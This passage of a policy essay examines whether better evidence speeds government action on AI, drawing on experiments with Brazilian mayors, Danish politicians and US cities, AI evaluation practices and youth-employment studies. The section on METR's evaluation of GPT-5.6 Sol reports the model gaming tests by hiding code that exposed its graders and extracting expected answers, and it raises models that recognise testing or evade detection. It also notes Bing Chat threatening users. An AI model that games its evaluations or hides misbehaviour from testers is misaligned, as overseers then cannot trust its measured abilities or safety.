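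More information can worsen a staff shortage, because staff have to read it. If the forecast of 165 models above the EU's compute threshold by the end of 2028 is right, and most of them reach the European market, the present safety unit would have about one person for every four models. Gabriele Mazzini, a lead author of the AI Act who left the Commission in 2024, blames the order in which officials worked. "Their goal was to pass the law and think about implementation later," he told reporters, according to The Indian Express. EU lawmakers have since amended the Act to provide more resources. Extra staff would still need managers willing to change established routines, and research on American cities suggests that this willingness is far from assured.

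Congress gave up some of its own capacity to assess technology in 1995, when the new Republican majority closed the Office of Technology Assessment to save money. The office had advised Congress on science and technology since the 1970s, and in its last years it had a staff of about 140 and a budget of about $22 million. A board of six Democrats and six Republicans, drawn equally from the House and Senate, supervised it. It published some 750 reports, which usually explained the evidence and set out several policy options without recommending one. Critics complained that its studies took too long and duplicated work done elsewhere.

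In 1983 the US Office of Technology Assessment reported that there was little scientific evidence for using lie detectors to screen employees. The report gave both parties a common set of facts, but Congress didn't ban most private employers from using the tests this way until 1988.

When the office closed, Congress lost both a supply of reports and specialists who worked for members of both parties, understood what committees needed to know and could check what companies told them. Other congressional agencies have taken over part of this work, and the Government Accountability Office has had a dedicated science and technology team since 2019. But members still improvise. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members formed a group in November 2026 to explain AI incidents to Congress quickly, drawing on their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence services.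 Some of those contacts may work for the company whose system caused the incident.

A revived office would be the clearest case of better information reducing delay, because Congress would have someone to interpret the evidence. It would have to work faster than the old one, whose full studies often took more than a year.

### The case for slow government

Some of this slowness is intentional. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock set out the reasoning in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Requiring more people to agree to a decision means fewer people are harmed against their will, but reaching the decision takes more time and effort. They argued that the best rule keeps the total of this harm and effort as low as possible, so it rarely lets one person decide or requires everyone to agree.

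The Senate's 99–1 vote against a ban on state AI laws is an example of a veto preventing a possible mistake. The ban would have lasted from 2025 to 2035, however much AI changed, and its supporters had put it in a budget bill that dealt mostly with other subjects. The vote protected the states' power to make stricter AI rules, although people who want such rules often complain about veto points.

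Consultation can also protect people a majority might overlook. Corporate Europe Observatory mentions that biased algorithms in the Netherlands, Britain and Australia falsely accused thousands of people of welfare fraud. Those people were a small share of the electorate, and officials might have found the errors sooner if they had consulted them or their advocates before relying on the software.

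Fast AI progress affects both of Buchanan and Tullock's costs. Delay does more harm because the technology changes further while lawmakers talk, which favours simpler procedures. But a hasty rule can also do more damage if it is hard to reverse, which favours careful procedures. A temporary duty to report incidents therefore needs fewer safeguards than a ten-year ban.

Vetoes protect whatever arrangement already exists, which for a new technology is often no rules at all. Supporters of a rule have to win at every stage, so companies that benefit from having no rules can block it by winning at just one. Consultation also favours those who can afford to take part, as the Commission's meetings suggest.

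Slowness is easiest to defend when someone uses the time to examine a proposal or hear objections. That argument does not justify leaving the EU's scientific panel without members for nearly two years, or putting off a bill because an election is coming.

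## Experiments on giving policymakers research findings

Past cases can't show whether a government that knew about a problem and did nothing would have acted if it had known more. Researchers can come closer to an answer by giving information to some officials, chosen at random, and withholding it from others. The two groups should be alike on average in money, politics and ability, so a later difference in what they do is probably due to the information. Several research teams have run such experiments, mostly with measures far cheaper and less disputed than an AI law.

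### A briefing for Brazilian mayors

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, tested whether research findings change what local governments do. Brazilian mayors were suitable subjects because voters elect them directly and they can make many decisions on their own. In late 2016, a convention in Brasília for mayors about to start a term drew 1,818 mayors of small and medium-sized municipalities. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a session on raising local tax revenue, using email and text messages, and did not invite the other 937.

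The session lasted 45 minutes. A local instructor showed the mayors a template for a letter reminding people to pay their taxes and presented results from randomised trials of such letters. In Peru, for example, a simple reminder had raised tax compliance by 10%, and a version adding that most people pay on time had raised it by 20%. The mayors took home a printed summary. Interviewers telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which mayors had been invited, and got answers from 81% of them.

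Of the invited mayors, 37.9% attended. Attending raised a municipality's chance of sending tax reminders by 10.3 percentage points. In the uninvited group, 31.7% of municipalities sent them. The table applies these results to 100 invited mayors.

| Of 100 invited mayors | Number |
|---|---|
| Did not attend | about 62 |
| Attended, and would have used reminders anyway | about 12 |
| Attended, and used reminders because of the session | about 4 |
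| Attended, and still did not use reminders | about 22 |

The figures of 12 and 22 are rough because they depend on the assumption that the mayors who attended would otherwise have used reminders as often as the uninvited group. That may not hold, since those who attended were younger and better educated than those who stayed away. The figure of four does not depend on this assumption. The researchers calculated the effect of attending by dividing the difference in adoption between invited and uninvited mayors by the attendance rate. Multiplying the result, 10.3 points, by the attendance rate therefore gives the effect of the invitation itself, about 3.9 points.

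The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points and a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) from about zero to 21 points. That amounts to between zero and eight extra adoptions per 100 mayors invited. The experiment is fairly good evidence that the session had some effect, but weak evidence about how large it was.

The estimate also gives a rough idea of how much of the problem was ignorance. Without the session, about 68% of municipalities would not have sent reminders. Attending cut this share to about 58%, a reduction of roughly 15%. If mayors had failed to send reminders only because they didn't know that reminders work, the session should have cut the share to nearly zero. Some mayors may have had good reasons not to send reminders, or may have needed more time, but most of the delay in this case seems to have had causes other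 than ignorance.

It is also unclear which part of the session mattered. Long afterwards, estimates of the letters' effect from municipalities whose mayors had attended were 20% closer to the 12% the instructor had presented. Tax officials' estimates improved too, so the mayors had probably passed the information on. But the session may also have worked by telling some mayors that such letters exist, or by making them think about tax collection. The latter is less likely, since attending did not increase the use of financial rewards for paying on time, another common way of collecting more tax. Hjort and colleagues accept that a plain recommendation, with no research behind it, might have worked just as well.

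### How officials revise their beliefs

In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues tested whether officials find research convincing. They recruited 764 officials, about half of them mayors, from 579 municipalities. Each official guessed how much a programme for young children would improve cognitive skills in their own municipality, learned the result of a real study from another country, and then guessed again.

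The officials wanted to know the results. Each had 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States and could give some up to see a study's finding. On average they offered 45 tickets, which the researchers valued at about $36. The researchers gave 80–90% of participants the finding without taking any tickets, to avoid testing only the most curious.

On average, an official's new guess was about two-thirds the old guess and one-third the study's finding. The guesses were in standard deviations, a common unit for the size of an effect. A gain of 0.2 is about what a Brazilian pupil learns in an extra year of high school. An official who expected a gain of 0.4 and read about a study that found 0.1 would move to about 0.3. About 28% of officials did not change their guess, and 15% moved away from the finding. Some of this is due to rounding, because officials could answer only in steps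 of 0.1.

Probability theory offers a standard for how much weight a finding deserves. Let π be the weight on the finding and 1 − π the weight on the old belief. An ideal reasoner would set

π = V(belief) ÷ (V(belief) + V(study)),

where V is the variance, a measure of uncertainty. It follows that π ÷ (1 − π), the weight on the finding relative to the weight on the old belief, equals V(belief) ÷ V(study). A study's variance shrinks in proportion to the number of people in it, so a study ten times as large should receive ten times the relative weight.

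The officials did give larger studies more weight, but much less than this rule requires. A Colombian study had 1,420 participants, 10.9 times as many as a Jamaican study with 130, but the officials gave it only 1.8 times the relative weight. A study from across the United States was 38 times as large as one from Michigan and received 5.4 times the relative weight. Part of this may be sensible, because an official who doubts that any foreign result applies to Brazil has a source of uncertainty that a larger sample does not reduce. But that official should also have preferred studies from countries more like Brazil, and on average the officials gave studies from Colombia and Jamaica no more weight than those from the United States.

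*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) found a similar weakness among about 400 people at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Participants responded too little to the width of confidence intervals. They also changed their beliefs more when a programme turned out better than expected than when it turned out worse. Officials who do this will end up too optimistic about programmes in general, even if the studies they read are accurate.

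The Brazilian officials showed little sign of this optimism. They gave a weight of 0.31 to findings worse than their guess and 0.33 to findings better than it, a difference that could easily be chance. They also didn't favour findings that confirmed what they already thought, and if anything reacted slightly more to findings that contradicted it. The two studies' results may differ because one tested mostly local politicians and the other international development professionals, or because Vivalt and Coville used hypothetical findings. The Brazilian test was also too small to rule out a moderate bias, with good news getting up to about 0.15 more weight than bad news.

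Both studies found that policymakers neglect uncertainty, so this is the safer conclusion, and it matters for AI. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. An official who overlooks the range would react in much the same way if it were 1.9 to 2.1. Paying for more precise measurements would then do little to improve that official's decisions, unless an adviser explained what the extra precision meant for the choice.

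### Evidence on a divided question

Unlike programmes for young children, the choice between public and private services divides Danish politicians along left-right lines. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Baekgaard and colleagues gave 954 Danish politicians figures on user satisfaction with two providers of a service and asked which provider had done better. Some politicians saw neutral labels, while others saw one provider labelled public and the other private. Those who saw the public and private labels were more likely to misread the figures when the correct answer contradicted their attitudes.

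Baekgaard and colleagues found that prior attitudes had a stronger influence when politicians received more evidence, although they had expected more evidence to eventually overcome this bias. One plausible reason is that a longer list of figures gives readers more to choose from. If AI regulation becomes a partisan issue, a long report on AI might therefore persuade some readers less than a short one.

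Zelizer's *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018) reports a more encouraging result from a field experiment in an American state legislature. He randomly assigned legislators to receive briefings on particular bills, and a briefing made them more likely to co-sponsor the bill. So working politicians can respond to information about real legislation. But co-sponsoring is a small commitment, and a bill with several sponsors may still never get out of committee. Much state legislation also causes no dispute between the parties, so his result doesn't contradict the Danish one.

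### Why American cities dropped changes that worked

The officials in all these experiments received evidence that others had produced. Governments that run their own trials should find the results easier to believe and use. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed 30 American cities that ran 73 randomised trials between 2015 and 2019 with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which tests small changes in how governments communicate. In a typical trial, a city sent some people with unpaid traffic fines the usual letter and others a simpler one, then compared how many in each group paid.

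The changes worked fairly well on average, raising the share of people who did what the city wanted by 1.9 percentage points from a base of about 15%. Conditions were also good for adoption, since city staff had helped design each change, lawyers and other officials had already approved it, and the cost was low. Each city received a short report and a presentation. When the researchers contacted the cities years later, 15 staff members mentioned the results, and 14 recalled them correctly.

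Yet the cities went on to use the tested change after only 20 of the 73 trials.

| Trials | Share adopted |
|---|---|
| All 73 | 27% |
| No tested version had a positive effect | 25% |
| Positive effect, but not statistically significant | 25% |
| Positive and statistically significant effect | 30% |
| The trial used a new communication | 12% (6 of 52) |
| The trial changed an existing communication | 67% (14 of 21) |

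The strength of the evidence made little difference. Cities were only slightly more likely to adopt changes that had clearly worked than changes that had shown no benefit. The size of the effect may have mattered more. Cities adopted 17% of the changes in the third of trials with the smallest effects and 38% in the third with the largest, but with about 24 trials in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

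The most important factor in adoption was whether the city had already been sending the letter or email before the trial. The researchers asked 118 people, mostly academics but also some staff of organisations that run such trials, to predict the results. Their average prediction for the overall adoption rate, 32%, was quite accurate. But they underestimated the difference between existing and new communications, expecting a gap of 11 percentage points when the real gap was 55.

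### Organisational inertia

DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to organisational inertia, which is organisations' tendency to keep existing routines regardless of the evidence. They base this conclusion partly on tests of other explanations.

The gap was just as wide for emails, texts and websites, which cost almost nothing to distribute, so the lack of a budget for printing and posting new letters probably doesn't explain it. Cities adopted 17% of new online communications and 83% of changes to existing ones. The gap also remained when the researchers compared trials within the same city, although only ten cities had trials of both kinds, and when they allowed for the policy area, the seniority of the staff and several other differences. These results make it less likely that the gap arose because the departments that already sent letters were better run.

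They explain inertia by dividing adoption into two decisions: whether to send anything, and what to write. The city decided long ago to send an annual letter about business taxes, and somebody already has the job of sending it, so adopting the better version means replacing the text. Nobody has the permanent job of sending a letter created for a trial, so it stops when the trial ends unless somebody finds staff for it. After 46 of the 52 trials of new communications, the city sent nothing.

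Among the 21 trials that changed an existing communication, cities adopted nine of the ten changes with a statistically significant benefit and five of the other 11. The numbers are small, but they suggest that officials use evidence when choosing between two versions of something they will do anyway. Evidence seems to have much less influence on whether they start something new.

The conclusion isn't certain, because nobody assigned existing and new communications at random. Some of the new messages may also have suited only one occasion, such as one trial's message encouraging residents to attend a town hall meeting. A city may have stopped sending such a message because the occasion had passed, rather than because of inertia.

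Evidence from other settings supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Kremer and colleagues (2019) studied 41 innovations funded by the American aid agency USAID. DellaVigna and colleagues report that innovations using an existing distribution network were three times as likely to spread widely as those that had to build one, but the ones using existing networks may also have been cheaper. DellaVigna and colleagues also reanalysed the Brazilian data. They estimated that the session persuaded a far larger share of the municipalities already sending letters to improve them than of the other municipalities to start sending them. This result is fragile, because under one definition of adoption the estimated share persuaded is above 200%, which is impossible, and a different model fits about as well.

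Because of inertia, the cities missed most of the benefit of trials whose labour and materials they had already paid for. If they had adopted every change that helped, and the effects had lasted, the targeted outcomes would have improved by an average of 2.7 percentage points. The changes they adopted delivered about 0.9 points, a third of the possible gain.

DellaVigna and colleagues surveyed city staff who had worked on 25 successful trials whose results were not adopted, along with 45 officials from other governments and networks. They asked both groups to rate how much seven kinds of support would help. Both rated priority from senior decision-makers highest, ahead of money, training and extra staff, and rated stronger evidence and simple reminders lowest. One respondent said evaluation work comes on top of people's regular jobs, so unless their manager expects it, "it falls off their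 priority list". These are opinions, and staff may prefer to blame their superiors, but the responses are consistent with the adoption figures.

The trials may have had some influence that the 27% doesn't count. After 22% of them, staff said that the city had used a similar idea elsewhere or had started running its own trials. This was more common when the original result was statistically significant. The finding depends on what staff chose to mention, but it suggests that good evidence can change how an organisation works even when it drops the measure tested.

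### An experiment with officials on AI

Experiments that give officials information about AI itself are rare. In *AI Education as State Capacity*, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2024) randomly assigned elite civil servants in Pakistan to training in AI. According to DellaVigna and colleagues' review of the field, the experiment covered 301 deputy ministers and measured their support for AI in policy. They group it with studies in which officials make mostly hypothetical decisions.

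Supporting the use of AI in government is also different from being ready to govern AI. Training could make an official more eager to buy AI systems, more worried about them, or both. A measure of support would capture the eagerness better than the worry, and neither reaction would show whether the official could draft or enforce a good rule.

In *Training Policymakers in AI*, the same researchers, Chen, Mehmood and Naseer (2021), registered a trial of an "AI for Policy" workshop that would use government records to follow actual policy outcomes. The trial also included a lottery for books, to separate the effect of the training from officials' existing demand for it. This matters because an official who is eager to learn about AI might change policy even without the training.

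### From tax letters to AI policy

A similar briefing on an AI law would probably have a smaller effect than the one in Brazil. The mayors there learned about a cheap, tested measure that would bring them revenue, that they could adopt on their own and that no company was lobbying against. Most information about AI describes a problem, such as a model that can break into computer systems, and nobody has run a set of randomised trials showing which rules reduce it.

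When a rule needs several people's agreement, information can greatly improve its chances and still leave it very likely to fail. Suppose three people must agree, and each independently has a 32% chance of doing so, the same as the share of uninvited Brazilian municipalities that used reminders. The chance that all three agree is about 3%. If a briefing raises each person's chance to 42%, the chance that all three agree more than doubles, to about 7%. If the briefing reaches only one of them, that chance rises to just 4%.

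Carrying out an AI law is also harder than sending a letter. Agte, Morales and colleagues point out that evidence has to exist, policymakers have to use it, and governments then have to implement the policy successfully. A city that adopts a better letter has little left to do once it has changed the text, but a government that requires testing of AI models has to hire people who can tell a good test from a bad one.

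Governments could respond to the lack of tested solutions by trying out AI rules in a few places first. China has done this on a large scale in other fields. Wang and Yang studied 633 policies that Chinese authorities tried out regionally, 54% of which were later rolled out nationally. But the results were probably biased, as DellaVigna and colleagues note, by how the authorities chose the sites and by the extra effort local politicians made during the trials. A pilot of an AI rule could be biased in the same way if the best-staffed regulator ran it, or if AI companies behaved better than usual during it.

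Information may do more for AI policy than it did in these experiments, because the stakes in the experiments were low. A city manager who ignores a letter that brings in slightly more money from fines may be reasonably choosing to spend her time elsewhere. Credible evidence that an AI model could disable a hospital's computers might persuade her superiors to make the subject a priority, which is the help that city staff said they needed most. Anthropic's warning about Mythos had some of this effect, but it changed the priorities of only a few members of Congress, not of Congress as a whole.

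Officials may also have less settled views on AI than on taxes or schools. The formula for weighing evidence gives a finding more weight when the old belief is uncertain. The Brazilian officials behaved roughly this way, giving the second study they saw about 30% less weight than the first. Early, reliable information about AI could therefore have an unusually large influence, particularly if it arrives before the parties take sides and politicians begin to interpret the figures as the Danish politicians did.

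The experiments also measured one briefing or trial at a time, so they captured little of the gradual influence research can have by informing voters, advisers and other governments. Information can also be a good investment even when its effect is small. If a 45-minute session leads four of every hundred invited municipalities to collect more tax, it may easily be worth its cost. One additional well-designed AI law could affect millions of people, so even a small increase in its chance of passing might justify spending a great deal on evidence.

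The finding about inertia applies most directly to AI, because inertia depends on how organisations work, not on how controversial a measure is. It implies that information about AI will have more effect when an agency can add it to something it already does. Lenders already had a duty to explain credit refusals, so the American consumer-finance agency could apply that duty to lenders that use AI, much as a city can change the text of an annual letter. The EU's scientific panel on advanced models had no existing routine to build on, and for a long time it had no members. But existing routines can also lead officials to focus on the wrong problem. An agency that adds a few questions about AI to an old inspection form may overlook risks that the form's designers never considered.

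None of these studies measured how much sooner governments act when they have better information. The researchers in Brazil checked once whether governments had acted, after 15 to 24 months, and those in the United States after two to six years. A briefing that led a government to send tax letters within two years would count as a success, but at AI's recent pace, a rule about a particular model might come too late if it took that long.

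American state legislatures would be a good place to test directly how briefings affect AI policy. They already consider enough AI bills for researchers to brief randomly chosen members on some bills and not on others, as Zelizer did, and then record when members sponsored, amended and voted on them. Researchers could also give some legislators only evidence of a danger and others a worked-out proposal as well. If only the second group acted sooner, that would mean legislators need worked-out proposals more than further warnings.

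## What can be known about AI in time to act on it

Nobody can brief legislators early about AI unless someone has already found out what the newest models can do and how they affect people. Several kinds of organisation now try to find this out for governments. But AI companies hold much of the evidence, and the models change while researchers are still studying them.

### Who reports on AI

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of a summit of governments at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in February 2026. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of the panel that reviewed the draft. The report makes no policy recommendations. It summarises existing research on the most capable general-purpose AI, so it depends largely on what companies and academics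 have already made public.

The United Nations General Assembly set up a 40-member panel in 2025, similar to the one behind the International AI Safety Report. Its remit is broader and includes languages, children's rights and the environment, but excludes military uses. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report in July 2026, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, whose preliminary report cites the safety report several times. Officials who find the same claim in both reports may therefore be relying on a single piece of evidence.

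Such summaries can also go out of date quickly. The UN panel wrote that employment of young Americans in jobs exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% relative to others. Six weeks later, an update of the best-known study reported a gap of 19%. A yearly report is more useful on subjects that change slowly, such as which countries have the most computing power.

Government testing institutes can examine a model directly, but usually only if its developer cooperates. Although the law requires some disclosures, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI finds that government experts mainly receive the test data developers choose to share. The panel contrasts this with the rigorous independent assessment of medicines and aircraft.

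Independent evaluators such as METR also need a company's permission. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided the finished model, a "railfree" version and the model's unedited reasoning. METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. METR says it understood that the staff were checking only for confidential material, and that it did not change any conclusions as a result of their review. But it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

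AI companies have the most information about their own models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published two weeks after METR's results, rated the model as having "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but not in AI self-improvement. OpenAI both set the thresholds and decided which ones its model had reached. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated frameworks of this kind in 2025, and most such efforts remain voluntary.

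Companies also have reasons to keep quiet. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some of its users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the document in court. Some of the information governments want may therefore not exist even inside the company.

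### One model, three measurements

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how hard measurement can be even with access to the model. METR tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, but the model often cheated. In one task, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software setup.

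The estimate depends on how METR treats these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes is nearly seven working weeks, is about 24 times the lowest. If the horizon doubles every four months, the choice of scoring rule changes the estimate as much as about 18 months of progress would. Leaving out the cheating doesn't solve the problem, because it removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more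 than five years of full-time work.

None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to do the task honestly, but counting it as a success probably overstates that ability. The best choice also depends on what the person using the result wants to know. A company that needs working software gains nothing from a program that only fools the tests, but a regulator worried about models breaking out of restrictions might be more interested in the cheating than in the task.

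METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. An official could use that conclusion without knowing the time horizon. However, because METR's own measurement had failed, the conclusion rested partly on other test scores from OpenAI, which made the evaluation less independent.

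METR also found the model's visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested OpenAI would notice more serious problems too. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since a model that had learned to avoid detection could produce the same test results as a safer one. METR says telling the two apart requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which ordinary testing before release doesn't provide.

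In other tests, models may have seen the answers during training, and they increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Some tests have become so easy that they barely distinguish a very good model from a better one. On one set of doctoral-level science questions, the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Evaluators are replacing question sets like this with tests in which a model must act in a simulated environment, but these cost more to build. The panel also wants testing to continue after release and to cover the whole product, including its tools and users, because a model may behave differently in use.

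### Whether AI is taking young people's jobs

The main studies disagree about how AI has already affected employment, even though this should be easier to find out than what a new model might do. They disagree partly because they measure different things.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same group of American firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks AI could affect. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest.

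These two changes produce the 19% figure. For every 100 young workers in exposed occupations in 2022, there are now 89. There would be 110 if their number had grown as fast as the number in less exposed occupations, so the actual number is 19% lower. About half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. The study found no comparable gap for experienced workers and no sign of mass job losses. Firms mostly hired fewer young people into exposed jobs rather than dismissing more of them.

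Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied the share of new hires who are junior, using résumé data on 243 million hires and 407 million online job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Considered alone, exposure to AI predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share by 2025 in highly exposed occupations, relative to much less exposed ones. Suitability for working from home, considered alone, predicted a fall of about the same size. When they included both factors in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

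Remote work could plausibly reduce junior hiring because new employees are harder to supervise and teach at a distance. The timing also fits, since Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT was released.

Researchers struggle to separate the effects of AI from those of remote work because the same jobs tend to be exposed to both. Software developers rank near the top on both measures, and electricians near the bottom. Jobs that rank high on only one measure are therefore especially informative. Lawyers and family therapists can often work from home but are relatively little exposed to AI, while bank tellers and receptionists are highly exposed to AI but usually have to work on site.

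Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the remote-work explanation on their own data. Even among jobs that people cannot do from home, young workers did worse in occupations more exposed to AI. The researchers also copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a decline in the junior share of hires. They conclude that the two studies' results differ because of their data. Definitions may also matter, since one study defines junior workers by age and the other by the job and the person's work history.

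Allowing for education weakens the AI explanation more than allowing for remote work does. In one version of the payroll analysis, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations halved, from 18 to 9 percentage points, once the researchers allowed for the share of workers with degrees. Part of the gap may therefore reflect some other problem for graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, in which case adjusting for education removes some of AI's real effect. When the researchers allowed for education, remote work and interest rates together, one estimate of the gap was 5 points, with a margin of error wide enough to include both no gap and a gap of 19 points.

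The payroll sample also differs from the country as a whole because it contains few firms with fewer than ten employees. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was about 13 points in the payroll data but only two in a large Census Bureau survey, and the survey figure could easily be due to chance. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources nearly agreed, at 23 and 21 points. Governments face a trade-off between recent and representative data. The payroll data were only about two months old when the study appeared, while the more representative survey stopped at 2024.

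Graduate unemployment is another measure. Unemployment among recent graduates was 5.7% in June 2026, compared with 4.1% for all workers, according to Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures cited in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026). This rate would miss some of the change found in the payroll study. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café counts as employed, even though she is missing from the exposed occupation. The rate also rises for reasons unrelated to AI. Fortune (2026) reports Federal Reserve research finding that remote work could explain as much as 64% of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic. *Class of 2026*, from the American think tank EPI, attributes much of graduates' difficulty to a low rate of hiring across the economy.

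| Evidence | What it measures | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Number of 22–25-year-olds in exposed jobs at American firms | 19% below the level needed to keep pace with less exposed jobs |
| Lambert and Schindler | Junior share of new hires in four countries | Little or no AI effect after allowing for remote work |
| New York Fed, cited by OPB | American graduates aged 22–27 who want a job and have none | 5.7%, against 4.1% for all workers |
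| Danish study, cited by the UN panel | Employment, hours and wages in Denmark | AI effects close to zero |

The UN panel treats the difference between Denmark and the United States as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be true, but the difference could as easily come from the studies' different methods or from the period covered. The Danish researchers linked surveys of who used AI to official employment records, and they looked only at the first two years after ChatGPT's release.

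### What a minister could conclude

A labour minister could reasonably conclude from this evidence that young people are finding it harder to get a first job in many office occupations, that AI may be one cause, and that AI has not yet caused mass unemployment. She could not say how much of the problem is due to AI, and she would be wrong to take the 19% figure to mean that AI had eliminated a fifth of young people's jobs.

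She can act before settling the dispute, because subsidising firms that train new staff could help whether the cause is AI or remote work. Other measures depend on which is the main cause. The University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring* suggests that if it is remote work, employers can do much of what is needed by organising office days around training and mentoring. If it is AI, fewer early-career jobs may come back, and Lambert and Schindler accept that governments would need more dramatic remedies.

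The minister could also pay for better data. The payroll researchers could not check which firms used AI, because ADP had removed the firms' identities. They describe the ideal source as frequent records on every employee, with age and occupation. A tax authority may already collect much of this. Unlike a university or a private payroll company, it could require every employer to add each worker's occupation and whether the firm uses AI for that kind of work.

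### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers face an evidence dilemma, in which they must either act on limited evidence or risk waiting too long. Bengio and colleagues wrote their report to help them with this choice. The choice is harder for AI than for most technologies because the evidence may describe models that companies have already replaced.

The panel's report is more cautious than António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, who launched it by saying "We can no longer say we did not know" (quoted in Global Issues, *'The science is here'*, 2026). The report says researchers cannot yet draw confident conclusions about AI's effect on jobs, its effect on productivity across the economy, or how much it would help terrorists make biological weapons. It counts over 40 types of instrument for governing AI but finds little evidence on how well they work. Governments therefore have reason to be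 concerned, but often lack the evidence to choose a rule.

How much evidence a government needs depends on the action it is considering. Suppose a danger would cause $1 billion of damage if it were real. A ban would prevent all of the damage but cost $500 million in lost business, so it is worthwhile only if the chance that the danger is real exceeds 50%. Suppose a requirement to report test results would cost $10 million, and officials would use the reports to prevent a tenth of the damage. The requirement is worthwhile if the chance exceeds 10%.

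With these invented numbers, the reporting duty would barely cover its cost if officials used the reports to prevent only 1% of the damage, even if the danger were certain. A reporting rule needs less evidence to justify it than a ban does, but its value depends on whether anyone acts on the reports.

### Rules whose purpose is to produce evidence

The main dispute is about how high the standard of proof should be. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors argued in a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy". They wanted researchers to establish the marginal risk of AI, meaning the danger it adds beyond existing tools such as search engines, and they wanted a plan that matched possible policies to different conditions in society. Bommasani and co-authors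 discussed how evidence should inform AI policy again in *Science* in 2025.

Casper and colleagues reply that requiring a high standard of proof can prevent governments from ever getting that proof. Companies disclose selectively, researchers study what is easy to measure, and a system can work well for years before it fails disastrously. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Casper and colleagues also compare some calls for more evidence about AI to the tobacco industry's campaign to delay regulation by exaggerating scientific doubt.

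They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how developers do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They argue that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but is a reason to require the label sooner. Process rules that mainly produce information are called evidence-seeking policy.

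Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for such policy. Governments could create institutes to study AI risks. They could require developers to register their most advanced models, even those used only internally, assess the risks themselves, pay for an independent assessment, and monitor a model after release. They could also require developers to report serious incidents, document their computing power and security, and say whether they have a procedure for shutting a model down. Regulators would see these documents in full, and the public would see redacted versions. Other goals include protecting whistleblowers, labelling AI-generated content and letting courts compare one developer's precautions with another's.

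By their count, in February 2025 the EU fully met nine of the 15 goals and partly met five. Britain met only one, by having a government institute. Information about AI is therefore scarce partly because of government decisions, not just because the technology changes quickly.

Casper and colleagues answer the objection that these duties are burdensome by noting that large developers have already promised to carry out some of the most demanding ones. Others fear that disclosure will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if policymakers concluded from the information that stricter rules were necessary, which would be a proper use of evidence.

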